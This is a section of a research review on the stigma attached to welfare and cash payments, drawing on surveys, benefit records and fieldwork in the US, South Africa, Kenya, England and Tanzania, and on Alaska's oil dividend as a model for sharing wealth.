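People who were told that a particular portion of the oil money was theirs demanded more from the person holding it. The fact that nobody had paid tax to raise the money did not by itself make people feel like owners, and neither did calling it the property of all Ugandans. A government that gives everyone an owner's share to win public acceptance of a fund should therefore expect harsher judgment when it pays out less than people think they are due.

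## Surveys and benefit records: which payments carry stigma

In the Abidjan and Berlin studies, people claimed money in a room with the other participants. Most claimants of real benefits deal with an office or a website, and how they feel about claiming depends partly on the programme's reputation. Surveys can compare the reputations of many programmes, and benefit records can show how often people conceal what they receive.

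### Four kinds of stigma

Lasky-Fink and colleagues surveyed 11,164 Americans in four studies between August 2024 and May 2025. They started with 49 statements about benefits, adapted from earlier research, and asked 1,528 people how much they agreed with each. They grouped the statements whose answers tended to rise and fall together, dropped the rest, and checked the grouping on another 1,260 people. This left 15 statements in four groups. The examples below use Medicaid.

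| Kind of stigma | What it measures | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | What people think of recipients | "Most people who receive Medicaid waste money when they have it" |
| Internalised | Shame about oneself | "I would be ashamed if I received Medicaid" |
| General anticipated | Expected contempt from others | "Other people would look down on me if they knew I received Medicaid" |
| Anticipated treatment | Expected treatment while claiming | "I would be treated poorly when applying for Medicaid" |

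Respondents scored lower on societal stigma than on the other three measures. They may have been too polite to criticise recipients, or they may judge themselves more strictly than they judge others. College graduates thought better of recipients than other people did, by 0.15 standard deviations, but expected to feel more ashamed of receiving benefits themselves, by 0.11. The largest differences were between conservatives and liberals, with conservatives scoring 0.91 standard deviations higher on societal stigma and 0.42 higher on internalised stigma.

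### Social Security and the means-tested programmes

Each of the 4,376 respondents in the main survey read about one of seven programmes, chosen at random. Six were means-tested, and the seventh was Social Security, which mainly pays retirement pensions. The means-tested programmes scored 0.31 to 0.74 standard deviations higher on stigma than Social Security. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score for a means-tested programme is higher than 62% to 77% of Social Security scores.

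Of the six programmes, rental assistance and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gives cash to poor families with children, carried the most societal stigma, and Medicaid carried the least. Food assistance, the Earned Income Tax Credit and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports older and disabled people with little money, fell in between. The gap in internalised stigma between TANF and Medicaid was 0.47 standard deviations, slightly larger than the gap between conservatives and liberals. Both political groups ranked the programmes similarly.

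Medicaid's low score fits other evidence. *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office’s health insurance coverage projections* concludes that stigma now has very little effect on Medicaid take-up, although earlier research found a larger effect.

Social Security's score is not enough to conclude that universal payments avoid stigma, because the programme differs from the others in several ways. Workers pay into it, most recipients are old, and rich and poor people both receive it.

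| Payment | Tied to work or contributions | Mostly for older people | Free of a means test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | Yes, recipients need earnings | No | No |
| SSI | No | Partly | No |
| TANF | Partly, through work rules | No | No |
| Medicaid | Mostly not | No | No |
| An equal payment to every adult | No | No | Yes |

No programme in the survey has the combination in the last row. A universal dividend might share Social Security's good reputation if that reputation comes from the lack of a means test, but would not if it comes from contributions.

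The means-tested programmes help somewhat to separate these explanations. The tax credit, which people must work to receive, carried less anticipated stigma than TANF or rental assistance, which is consistent with the idea that earning a payment protects recipients. But Medicaid, which most recipients get without any work condition, carried no more societal stigma than the tax credit. A programme therefore does not seem to need a work condition to have a good reputation, although Medicaid pays for treatment rather than giving recipients money.

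A payment's good reputation with the public may also protect its recipients from stigma less than it seems to. *The association of safety-net program participation with government perceptions, welfare stigma, and discrimination* surveyed caregivers of young children in low-income Californian families. Those who received the tax credit were more likely to perceive social stigma than those who did not, and the same was true of food assistance.

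### Shame and willingness to apply

In total, 59.2% of respondents said they would apply for TANF if they qualified, compared with 74.7% for Medicaid. Among people on low incomes, willingness to apply was 18.8 percentage points lower for each extra standard deviation of internalised stigma. The difference was 12.3 points for societal stigma and smaller for the two kinds of anticipated stigma.

If shame deters people at about that rate, the 0.47 gap in internalised stigma between TANF and Medicaid would account for eight or nine of the 15.5 points between them. But shame may not cause the reluctance. Respondents answered both questions in the same sitting, and someone who never expects to need TANF might say that they would be ashamed of it and that they wouldn't apply, even if shame wouldn't be the reason. Claiming may also reduce shame. Current recipients of benefits scored 0.37 standard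 deviations lower on internalised stigma than other people, perhaps because they had got used to claiming, or because people who felt more ashamed had never claimed.

Societal stigma was more closely related to policy preferences. Respondents with one standard deviation more societal stigma were 0.40 standard deviations more tolerant of hurdles such as work and documentation requirements, and 0.27 to 0.35 standard deviations less supportive of spending more on programmes for the poor. Voters with a low opinion of recipients can therefore reduce take-up, even among people who feel no shame about claiming, by supporting rules that make claiming harder.

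An experiment on food assistance supports the distinction between shame and fear of others' judgment. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Research on Food Assistance Attitudes Shows People Overestimate Stigma Around Welfare*, Lee-Yoon, Wu and colleagues found that people rated their own disdain for those eligible at 1.95 out of seven, while others guessed the public's disdain at 3.05. In a follow-up with nearly 1,300 people, those who read an article correcting this overestimate expected less stigma and were more willing to apply, at 5.98 against 5.62 on a seven-point scale.

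Nearly 1,600 Californians who qualified for food assistance but did not receive it also expected less stigma after reading the article. They were no more willing to apply, however, so fear of what others think was probably not their main obstacle. Lasky-Fink and Linos tested destigmatising messages, which reduced shame. Households that received these messages requested about 18% more applications than households that received plain information, though the difference could be due to chance.

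### Invented programmes

Real programmes come with a history and a typical recipient, so comparing them cannot show which feature causes the stigma. Lasky-Fink and colleagues therefore ran a conjoint experiment, in which a computer assembles imaginary options from randomly chosen features. Each of 4,000 respondents saw four pairs of government programmes side by side. The descriptions varied in ten ways:

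- the programme's purpose, the form of the benefit, how long it lasted and what it required of recipients
- the income limit
- the make-up of the recipients by parenthood, race, gender, immigration status and employment

For each pair, respondents chose the programme they would be more ashamed to take part in, or said there was no difference. They answered similar questions about the other kinds of stigma. The computer chose each feature at random, so programmes that paid unrestricted cash were on average otherwise the same as those that did not, and if respondents picked the cash programmes as shameful more often, it was because of the cash.

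The effects pull in different directions for anyone who wants a universal payment without conditions.

| Change in the programme | Who answered | Change in the chance of being picked as more stigmatised |
|---|---|---|
| Income limit for a family of three rises from $10,000 to $58,000 | Everyone | Down 3.9 to 4.9 points, depending on the kind of stigma |
| Benefits in kind become unrestricted cash | Everyone | Up 1.9 points for shame |
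| Heavy requirements become light ones | Conservatives | Up 3.7 points for shame |
| Heavy requirements become light ones | Liberals | Down 3.2 points for shame |

According to the paper's abstract, designs that simplify access raise stigma. But having fewer requirements raises stigma only among conservatives; liberals said they would be more ashamed of a programme with demanding requirements. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) summarises the research more carefully, saying the effect appears "particularly among conservative respondents".

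Adding up the effects gives a rough comparison between a cash payment with a high income limit and few requirements and a strict programme of in-kind benefits for the very poor. Liberals would be about five or six percentage points less likely to pick the cash payment as more shameful. Conservatives would be about one point more likely to pick it, because the shame of cash and light rules would slightly outweigh the gain from wider eligibility. These estimates mix effects on all respondents with effects on each political group, and they assume that the effects simply add together. Benefits lasting up to five years also attracted more stigma than those lasting up to six months, by about as much as cash did compared with in-kind benefits, so a permanent payment might carry a little more stigma than these estimates suggest.

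Other results favour a universal payment. Respondents attached more stigma to programmes whose recipients were more often unemployed, Black, female or immigrants. The recipients of a universal payment have the same make-up as the country as a whole. The survey varied the income limit and the make-up of the recipients separately, so a broad programme should benefit from both.

A limit of $58,000 is still a means test, and nobody in the experiment judged a payment that goes to everyone. The results therefore don't show whether a universal payment would reduce stigma more than a high limit does. It might, because in Besley and Coate's model of inference, receiving what everybody receives reveals nothing about a person, but it might reduce stigma less if people resent paying rich or idle neighbours.

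The survey also did not vary the source of the money. All the programmes were run by the government, and respondents presumably assumed that taxes paid for them. A payment with the same income limit and rules might or might not have carried less stigma if the money had come from an oil fund or company shares. Adding the funding source as an eleventh feature would have been an easy way to test this.

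Enrolment data also make it harder to tell how much wider eligibility helps by reducing stigma. Anders and Rafkin found that when several US states raised the income limit for food assistance, enrolment rose among people who already qualified. An early draft of their paper reported an online experiment in which the limit affected stigma, which might explain the rise. According to Anders's *Research* page, the version due to appear in a journal attributes the rise to better information instead. People may hear about a programme, or realise that they qualify, when more people around them qualify. A universal payment could therefore reach more people without improving anyone's opinion of it.

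### What people hide from interviewers

All these surveys depend on what people say about shame. In *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag looked instead at whether people admit to receiving benefits. They matched New York State households' answers to two national surveys with the state's payment records for 2007 to 2012.

In the larger survey, 25% of the 79,707 households that had received food assistance did not report it, compared with 59% of the 4,595 that had received cash welfare. Few households reported benefits they had not received. The gap between food and cash is consistent with TANF's poor reputation, but people also forget payments or confuse one programme with another, so the researchers did not attribute every unreported benefit to stigma.

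They asked instead whether recipients were less likely to hide a benefit in census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, where more households received it. After they controlled for income and other differences between households, the share of recipients who hid food assistance was 0.9 points lower for each additional 10 points in the share of households receiving it. For cash welfare, it was 3.2 points lower. A household in a tract where 40% received food assistance would be nearly three points less likely to hide it than a similar household in a tract where 10% did, which is a small part of the 25%.

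Perhaps people in poorer areas are simply more open with interviewers. Celhay, Meyer and Mittag tested this in several ways.

The researchers compared areas by distance to the nearest welfare office, which affects how many people claim but should not affect whether a recipient tells the truth. This gave a somewhat larger effect for food assistance, of 1.5 points, but the estimate for cash welfare was too imprecise to be useful. Recipients in areas with more claimants were no more or less likely to refuse a question about their earnings, which suggests that they were not more cooperative in general.

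Local participation in food assistance made no difference to whether recipients concealed their benefits when they answered by post, but it made more difference among those who spoke to an interviewer than in the full sample. The two groups were not randomly assigned, since interviewers contacted only households that had not returned the form. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people hide benefits out of embarrassment.

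People in areas where few others claimed benefits were more reluctant to admit claiming them, even though the interviewer was a stranger who would not tell the neighbours. They seem to have absorbed the local view of claiming, which makes it harder to distinguish expected from internalised stigma.

Food assistance had the same name, source and rules throughout New York State, so differences in stigma between neighbourhoods cannot come from how the government described the payment or who funded it. They come from how ordinary it was to receive it, which supports paying everyone, whatever the payment is called.

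### Work requirements and political outlook

The conservatives in the conjoint experiment would have been less ashamed of a programme that required more of them. *Are Conservatives Less Likely Than Liberals to Accept Welfare?* (Goenka and Thomas, 2022) examined whether this affects who claims. Food assistance had required adults to work or do community service for at least 20 hours a week, unless they were ill or caring for others. In 2009 the federal government made it easier for states to waive the rule, and 42 states and the District of Columbia waived it until 2013.

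Goenka and Thomas compared enrolment in these places from 2005 to 2013 with the Republican share of the presidential vote. While the requirement applied, Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states had similar enrolment among people on low incomes. Afterwards, a state whose Republican vote share was one standard deviation above average had enrolment about four percentage points lower than an average state.

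These data describe states, not people, so they do not establish that conservatives enrolled less often than liberals. Low-income residents of a Republican state may vote Democratic or not at all. The waiver also came during a deep recession, and the government changed other parts of the programme at about the same time. Controlling for incomes, benefit amounts and administrative spending left the result much the same, but other differences between the states could still explain it. Enrolment also rose in Republican-leaning states after the waiver, but by less.

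To study individuals, the researchers ran online experiments with Americans whose household income was below $50,000. Participants read about a new food assistance programme, with or without a work requirement, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to take part. Another experiment used brochures, and one group's brochure included a testimonial from a recipient who said the help had made her a better member of her community. The table gives estimates for people one standard deviation either side of the average political position.

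| Experiment | Programme | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 people | Work required | 3.81 | 3.87 |
| 288 people | No work required | 5.65 | 2.81 |
| 421 people | Work required | 3.91 | 3.76 |
| 421 people | No work required | 4.91 | 3.75 |
| 421 people | No work required, community testimonial | 5.07 | 4.75 |

In both experiments, the work requirement closed the gap between liberals and conservatives, largely by putting liberals off. In the larger experiment, it made no difference to conservatives. Neither group was enthusiastic about a programme with a work requirement. When no work was required, conservatives' answers differed sharply between the experiments, which suggests that how reluctant they are depends a good deal on how the programme is presented.

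Goenka and Thomas attribute that reluctance to loyalty, respect for authority and purity, which psychologists call binding moral values. People who hold these values strongly may feel that they burden their community by taking help without giving anything back. In one experiment, participants who first read about an ancient warrior known for loyalty and tradition were less willing to join a programme that did not require work than those who read about a compassionate, fair warrior (3.65 against 4.57). The description made no difference when the programme required work. But in the experiment with 288 people, binding values accounted for only about an eighth of the gap between conservatives and liberals. The researchers acknowledge that conservatives may also want to keep their distance from a group that others look down on.

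On this evidence, a work requirement is one way to make help acceptable to conservatives, but there may be others. The testimonial raised their willingness by one point without requiring anyone to work, and it had almost no effect on liberals. Similarly, in Nairobi, a message about helping one's community reduced stigma more reliably than one about individual success. In both cases, people could see themselves as contributing after they received the money instead of earning it beforehand. Anderson's broad view of contribution fits this better than a strict rule that people must work first. A fund that described its payments as an owner's share might satisfy the same people if they believed that owners owe nothing in return, but these experiments did not test that description.

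The experiments recorded only what people said they would do, and people who need food may be less particular when they have to choose. According to Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, a 2025 federal law has since changed whom the work requirements cover, so researchers could compare states again. They would have to account for another change in the same law, which makes states pay more of the programme's administrative costs.

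## Interviews and fieldwork: how recipients explain the money

Researchers have interviewed recipients at home and joined them in queues, in some cases for months, to learn how they explain the money to themselves. Surveys can rank benefits by the shame people attach to them, but they provide little information about these explanations.

### A tax refund in Boston

Jennifer Sykes and colleagues studied the Earned Income Tax Credit in *Dignity and Dreams* (2015) and described the study for general readers in Contexts' *A Hand Up for Lower-Income Families*. They interviewed 115 parents in the Boston area about six months after each had received a tax refund of at least $1,000. According to PHI's *EITC Offers Financial Relief and Dignity to Low-Income Workers* (2015), the interviews were in 2007 and 87% of the parents had earned less than $35,000 in the previous tax year. Nearly half had at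 some point received TANF, the cash welfare programme, so they could compare the two payments from experience.

Tracy Sherman, a 28-year-old medical coder and single mother of two, had turned to TANF after her baby's father relapsed into drinking. She also received food stamps, and said that "every time I used it, I felt like crap". But she looked forward to her $3,500 tax refund all year. The amount alone does not explain her preference, because TANF had paid her $800 a month, which adds up to more than the refund in five months. The refund also differed from welfare in its work rule, name, timing and the office that handled it.

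Most parents didn't understand the tax rules in detail, but they knew they got the refund because they had children, worked and earned little. They saw it as a reward for working to provide for their families. One father's remark, "It's not like I'm poor", became the title of a Boston Fed article by Sarah Halpern-Meekin, a member of the team. Work rules alone can't protect recipients' dignity, because TANF has them too. But the tax credit at first rises with earnings and arrives after the work is done, so it looks more like a bonus than a test.

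The word "refund" implies that the government is giving people their own money back, and this was partly true. Many families deliberately had too much tax taken from their wages to save money and avoid a bill. Parents often did not know how much of the cheque was their own overpaid tax and how much was a benefit, and Halpern-Meekin thinks this confusion helped protect them from stigma. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler found that nearly half of the tax credit recipients in her survey said they took part in no government social programme. Some of the comfort may therefore depend on people not realising that they receive a benefit, so a government that wanted people to understand its payments could not count on that comfort.

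The tax office mattered because people of all incomes file taxes, so in the terms of Besley and Coate's model, filing a return reveals nothing about a person's character. Many of the parents used commercial tax preparers such as H&R Block, which treated them as customers. By contrast, East Boston's old welfare office still had the words "Overseers of the Public Welfare" above its door. The researchers also recruited at Head Start centres, which serve young children from poor families, to find parents who filed their own taxes or had help from a relative or friend. Comparing these parents with H&R Block's customers could show how much the welcome at the office contributed.

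The lump sum helped because of what people could buy with it. Earnings covered only about 68% of the families' monthly expenses, and only five of the 115 families had no debt. Families spent about half of the refund money on everyday expenses, overdue bills and debts, and a tenth on treats. Tamara Bishop, an assistant preschool teacher, took her children to the cinema and let them have popcorn. One mother said that such spending made people feel like "real Americans". Spread over a year, Tracy's refund would have come to about $290 a month, which she could easily have spent on groceries. Any large annual payment might have this effect, whatever the payer called it.

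Every parent experienced these four features together, so the interviews cannot show their relative importance. The parents emphasised work, but that is also the most flattering explanation for them. The researchers recruited only people who had claimed the credit, which leaves out anyone too ashamed to do so. The Californian survey is another reason for caution, because recipients of the credit perceived more social stigma than other caregivers. It found no difference in perceived discrimination, however.

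The father who said he was not poor also kept his self-respect partly by distinguishing himself from people who were. A payment that went to everyone would not set him apart from them.

### Neighbours and the state in South Africa

Work played a smaller part in how people talked about income support in the South African town that Ekeland calls Alexandra. Ekeland did fieldwork there from September 2019 to October 2020, mainly among people aged 20 to 45 in one of the town's two townships. Most of them were unemployed or in casual jobs. People there distinguished between depending on people they knew and depending on institutions.

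Bradley, a former army officer with four children, used to borrow from his married sister. He stopped when he heard that her husband was telling people Bradley lived off the husband's salary, and then struggled to pay for food and electricity. Another resident, Mark, preferred loan sharks to friends. The loan sharks kept his identity card as security but were discreet, whereas friends wanted to know how he would spend the money and watched him if he was late repaying.

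People who received state grants acknowledged that they depended on the government but did not feel indebted to it. They found the applications tedious but the procedures mostly fair. The state, unlike someone they knew, could not gossip about them. Similarly, people in Abidjan and Berlin were much more willing to claim in private than in public.

The state's distance also protected its reputation. About 500 people had signed up for its food parcels, but only about thirty parcels arrived, in mid-May 2020. Many residents concluded that somebody had removed the rest, and suspicion fell mostly on the local committee, which had not been directly involved in that delivery. Two unemployed community leaders who had organised the committee's own parcels were so worn down by the rumours that they considered stepping down.

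The committee had presented its parcels as a gift. Some residents preferred to call them a share, and they directed their claim at the town's small shops, all run by immigrants, which they accused of profiting from the crisis by raising prices. They did not base the claim on land, although many were descendants of farmworkers. After the delivery they complained about the contents and avoided seeming too grateful, and their fear of being indebted soon faded. Ferguson's idea of a rightful share would predict this. The idea also carries a risk, because people who claim a share may look for somebody who is withholding it, and these residents chose immigrants.

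Closeness to the giver was only one problem with the parcels. Residents were generally positive about a soup kitchen that some of the same leaders later planned, which would serve any child until the pot was empty. A soup kitchen was a familiar idea and fed children, but it also spared the organisers from choosing between households. Ekeland had joined the committee and could not tell how much conversations about its meetings had influenced residents' views.

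### The Child Support Grant

The state seemed less kind to mothers who applied for the Child Support Grant, which paid 310 rand (about $29) a month per child in 2014. Between November 2011 and June 2012, Wright and colleagues held 30 focus groups with almost 200 women in the Eastern and Western Cape, and interviewed 16 of them in depth. In 26 of the groups, women described how applying had damaged their dignity.

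Some recipients had queued from five in the morning, but staff left at four in the afternoon without saying anything. Officials asked women why they had so many children without a husband, or accused them of getting pregnant for the money. "They treat us like we're begging for that money, like it's theirs," said a woman in Khayelitsha, a township in Cape Town. South Africans have a constitutional right to social security, but these officials behaved as if they were handing out gifts. Recipients complained less about collecting the money each month, though in one suburb passers-by said aloud that the women in the queue did not deserve it.

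The same women said the grant protected their dignity because it helped them look after their children. One was glad that her son had some of the things other children had. Others said the amount was too small to protect anyone's dignity. One group could feed their children well for only part of the month and borrowed from loan sharks for the rest.

The focus groups may have drawn out more complaints than the women would have volunteered, because each one opened with the line of the constitution that guarantees everyone's dignity. The 16 interviews did not begin this way. The contrast with Alexandra may also come from the questions, since Ekeland's participants were comparing the state with their neighbours, while the women in the focus groups were recalling particular officials. People can be comfortable depending on a distant state and still resent the officials they deal with.

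*Dignity and Stigma among South African Female Cash Transfer Recipients* (Hochfeld and Plagerson, 2011) draws on interviews with eight women in Soweto. The grant eased the stigma of being poor. The women called the public's prejudice against recipients unjust, but they applied the same prejudice to other recipients.

*Free money's ideological nature* (Lassak and Schmidt, 2023) cites research in which many young South African men found grants emasculating. A mother can see the Child Support Grant as helping her do something that others value, but a young man without a job may have no such explanation. This is close to Krebs's worry that money cannot replace recognition for a contribution.

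### Money from nowhere in western Kenya

Around Kaleko, a market town in western Kenya, people knew too little about the givers, unlike in Alexandra, where people knew them too well. Schmidt's first article about refusals of GiveDirectly's cash drew on 15 long interviews. The later article with Lassak drew on about forty, conducted in February 2020, March 2021, and July and August 2022. Schmidt spoke to recipients, people who had refused, church and community leaders, and former staff of the charity.

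Faith, a market trader of about forty, feared the programme from the start. GiveDirectly had no office in Kaleko, did not involve local people, and sent the money privately to recipients' phones. She could not find out who was receiving it, and she and her women's group did not know "where the money actually came from". She came to believe rumours linking the charity to a secret society that offers wealth in exchange for a relative's life. She rejected the money because nobody she trusted had explained it, and she did not complain of humiliation.

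Politicians who wanted to draw people away from GiveDirectly made use of this by calling their own campaign handouts "little but clean and clear money". People could at least tell where a handout came from and what the politician wanted in return. A former GiveDirectly officer told Schmidt that one politician had tried to become the charity's local face, failed, and then spread rumours about the organisation.

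Philister, a farmer and mother of eight, liked the secrecy that alarmed Faith. She had missed her chance to enrol because of an accident. At her church, members who needed help had to explain their problems to a group, and everyone then knew how much they had received. She said GiveDirectly "gives to you and you alone". Almost all the poorer people preferred money sent to individuals, while most better-off people wanted the village to decide together.

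Privacy protected recipients' dignity, but secrecy about the payer reduced its legitimacy. A payer could avoid this conflict by publishing the source of the money, the rules and the total while keeping recipients' names private.

Some people in Siaya, the home county of Barack Obama's father in western Kenya, explained the money with a rumour that Obama had arranged it with Raila Odinga, a politician revered by the area's Luo people. According to the rumour, the money made up for losses the Luo had suffered through political injustice, including two elections they believed were stolen from Odinga. Schmidt also interprets the rumour as a claim to a share of wealth that came to the Luo through a kinsman. Several field officers said it helped people accept the programme.

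The story may also help explain why refusals were so much rarer in Siaya than around Homa Bay, though the only evidence for this is the impression of staff. It was untrue, so it seems a reason only has to be believable to help people accept money.

In a separate article, Schmidt argues that payers should stop presenting cash transfers as gifts and treat them as repayment of a debt. That would give recipients a reason to accept the money, but it would also invite them to ask how large the debt is, and donors may not agree that they owe one.

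### When recipients have a reason and still feel stigma

In Boston, Alexandra and Siaya, people were most comfortable with money when they could explain why it was theirs and the payer could not use it as leverage over them. Several other studies complicate this pattern.

Thiel (2022), in *‘It Isn't Charity because We've Paid into it’*, analysed 35 interviews with 40 benefit claimants in Essex, England, from the summer of 2014. The UK government had recently cut their benefits, for instance by about £14 a week for each bedroom it considered spare. The interviewer asked about income and daily life, and stigma came up in every interview. Like the Boston parents, participants saw their benefits as an earned return, not charity, because they had paid taxes and cared for others. They still felt stigmatised, and one woman said, "I've become a non-person, I've become a number."

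Part of the reason may be that their weekly incomes, not counting help with rent, were only £70 to £110. The government also contradicted their explanation by justifying the cuts as fairness to taxpayers, which implied that claimants were not taxpayers. In Boston, the tax system supported what parents believed about themselves.

Depending on an impersonal state is not always easier than depending on neighbours. *'Everything takes too long and nobody is listening'* (Mustafa, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 22 people in north-east England between March and October 2016. One interviewee compared visiting the Jobcentre, the state office for jobseekers and benefits, to "going in a piranha tank". All 22 had sought benefits help from an advice charity, so their experiences were probably worse than average.

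In Tanzania, recipients of state money behaved as if it were a gift. Lassak spent three months in 2018 in the government offices of a south-western district and surveyed forty people who received about $5 a month from the state. Officials told them to invest the money, usually in chickens. Each payment of 20,000 shillings had to last two months and could buy about 20 kilograms of maize flour.

On one payday, recipients stood up to thank the programme, and Lassak felt as if she were watching a play in which everyone knew their part. Most recipients also expressed thanks in the surveys, but a district officer was always present, which may have encouraged them to do so. Three older women openly rejected the advice to invest. "Do you know what a chicken costs?" asked one of them, Aisha. Lassak and Schmidt interpret her attitude as a claim to a rightful share, although officials treated the money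 as a favour.

| Payment | Why recipients thought they should have it | Response from officials and others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit, Boston | They worked and raised children | The tax system treated them like other filers | Pride and anticipation |
| Child Support Grant, South Africa | They cared for children and had a right to it | Some officials and passers-by disputed it | Pride in providing, humiliation in applying |
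| Benefits, Essex | They had paid taxes and cared for others | The government suggested otherwise | Stigma, which they argued against |
| State cash, Tanzania | Most treated it as the state's help | Officials expected thanks and investment | Thanks, at least in front of officials |
| Charity cash, Siaya | Some believed that Obama had sent it | Neighbours repeated the story | Wide acceptance |
| Charity cash, Homa Bay | Many had no reason they trusted | Some politicians and churches spread suspicion | Widespread refusal |

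The table suggests that a reason for the payment protects recipients only if the people around them, especially those who handle the payment, also accept it. If so, telling people they own a fund would do little to help them at an office where staff treated them as beggars. But this explanation comes from the same cases it explains, so they cannot count as a test of it.

### Reasons, causes and numbers

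People may be wrong about why they did something, as recipients in Nairobi seem to have been when they rated the messages they heard. Some people who refused cash in Homa Bay may have mentioned blood sacrifice because everyone else was giving that explanation. Millicent Ouma, who was still hoping for the money, thought that richer people and earlier recipients had spread the rumours to keep poorer people down. GiveDirectly reports that programmes for HIV, water and education had also met resistance in the area, so people may have distrusted outside organisations more than free money.

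Most of these studies also left out people who did not claim, the group that matters most for take-up. The team in Boston selected 120 parents at random from about 330 who had completed a short survey, and 115 took part, but all of them had claimed. Wright and colleagues recruited women where the grant was paid out, so they missed anyone who had given up in the queue to apply. Of these studies, only Schmidt's sought out people who had turned money down.

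Small samples can easily miss a common view. If a quarter of all grant recipients felt no shame, a researcher who picked eight recipients at random would have a 10% chance of meeting none who felt that way (0.75^8). With 40 people the chance would be about one in 100,000, but the 40 in Essex were not a random sample, because they had answered a letter sent through their landlords.

Researchers would learn more about causes from interviews if they added them to experiments. In Denver, for example, Lasky-Fink and Linos could have interviewed a few dozen tenants who had applied from each postcard group. That might have shown whether applicants remembered the reassuring words after dealing with the office.

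## Alaska's oil dividend

In Alaska, unlike in most places where researchers have interviewed recipients, the state and most recipients agree on why the money is due. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident an equal yearly sum from a fund it built with oil money, on the grounds that the oil belongs to Alaskans. Many proposals for sharing AI wealth cite this dividend as a model.

### From oil to cheques

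Oil companies found large reserves on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay in 1967. The state's budget was $124 million in 1969, but in 1981 it collected $3.7 billion from petroleum, according to *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruling that struck down the first version of the dividend. Legislators quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which must receive at least 25% of the state's mineral income. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

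The Alaska Permanent Fund invests in a wide range of public and private assets. Jones and Marinescu (2022) report in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* that oil revenue fell from 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016. Alaskans still call the payment an oil dividend, but most of it now comes from investment returns.

Under a formula in state law, officials divide about a tenth of the fund's total earnings over the previous five years equally among that year's eligible applicants. If the fund earned $10 billion over five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would get about $1,670. People must apply every year and have lived in Alaska for at least 12 months. Children receive as much as adults. Refugees and permanent residents without US citizenship qualify, but people who spent the previous year in prison for a felony do not.

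Between 1982 and 2015 the dividend ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015. It reached $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs. The legislature no longer follows the formula, and for 2026 it chose $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief. According to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), payments began on October 1.

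Alaskans can spend the dividend as they like. White (2026), in *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, passed on a financial adviser's suggestion to save $400, spend $400 and splurge with the rest. In Tanzania, by contrast, officials told the recipients of state cash whom Lassak met that they should buy chickens.

### Fifty dollars for each year of residence

The legislature originally chose unequal payments, with each adult's amount based on how long they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. In the 1980 law that created the dividend, it wrote that the money came from "natural resources belonging to them as Alaskans", which presented the dividend as an owner's share. But the state defended the unequal amounts partly as recognition of what residents had contributed over the years, which also made the dividend an earned return.

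Each year of residence was worth $50 in the first payment.

| Adult resident | Years counted | First payment |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived a year ago | 1 | $50 |
| Arrived ten years ago | 10 | $500 |
| Arrived twenty years ago | 20 | $1,000 |
| Resident since statehood | 21 | $1,050 |

The twenty-year resident would have received $1,000, twenty times the newcomer's $50. In a town with 50 adults of each kind, the state would have paid $52,500 in total, which would have come to $525 each if split equally. The state expected the dividend to be nearly four times as large by 1985, which would have widened the gap from $950 to almost $3,800.

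Time in Alaska is a poor measure of contribution. Someone who had done nothing useful there for twenty years would have received $1,000, while a welder who had lived there for two years would have received $100. During the debate on the law, Representative Randolph told the legislature that without newcomers' skill and money nobody could have built the pipeline that made the dividend possible.

The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the law by three votes to two. Dimond dissented in *Williams v. Zobel*, objecting that the only difference between a person who got $1,050 and one who got $50 was twenty years of residence. In June 1982 the US Supreme Court reversed the decision by eight votes to one, holding that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

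The state had given three reasons for paying long-standing residents more. It wanted to encourage people to stay in Alaska, make them care about prudent management of the fund, and reward past contributions. Chief Justice Burger answered that the first two could not justify payments for the years from 1959 to 1980, because payments cannot influence decisions that people have already made. He held that a state may not pursue the third, because accepting it would let states ration university places or set taxes by length of residence, and so divide citizens into permanent classes.

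Two other justices were troubled by what the law implied about people's standing, which was in effect a concern about outer dignity. Justice Brennan thought the law rested on the premise that "some citizens are more equal than others". Justice O'Connor saw nothing wrong in principle with rewarding contributions, and suggested that a state could pay people for years of volunteer work. But she objected that Alaska had given newcomers a lower status than oldtimers.

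The case shows that American states cannot easily pay an earned return based on length of residence. It is much weaker evidence of how recipients would have felt, because the Court blocked the payments while the case was going on, so no one received $50 while a neighbour received $1,050.

### Income, entitlement or handout

In 2017 the Economic Security Project, an American group that promotes cash payments, commissioned a telephone survey of 1,004 Alaskan voters. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017) compares the answers with those from a University of Alaska survey of 1,014 adults in 1984. The statements below are shortened, and their exact wording is in Harstad Research's *Alaska Statewide Voter Telephone Survey* (2017). Interviewers read the statements to about half of the 2017 sample, so each 2017 figure has a margin of error of about four points.

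| Statement | Agreed in 1984 | Disagreed in 1984 | Agreed in 2017 | Disagreed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "As owners", residents "are entitled to an equal share" of the fund's earnings | 78% | 12% | 84% | 5% |
| Paying residents directly is better than letting the legislature spend the money | 75% | 16% | 75% | 9% |
| Dividends are an important source of income in my community | 48% | 47% | 79% | 11% |
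| Many people have wasted much of their dividend on things like liquor or drugs | 45% | 41% | 43% | 32% |
| How people spend dividends should not decide whether the programme continues | 87% | 10% | 87% | 4% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that Alaskans judge the dividend differently from welfare. More than two in five voters agreed with a common complaint about welfare recipients, but hardly anyone thought it was a reason to end the payments. Van Oorschot's deservingness criteria seem to matter little here, as one would expect if people think of recipients as owners.

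The ownership result is weaker than it looks. The statement begins by telling respondents that they are owners. It also combines ownership, entitlement and equality, so someone who agreed with only one might still have said yes. Respondents heard no alternative, such as a statement that the dividend was help from the state.

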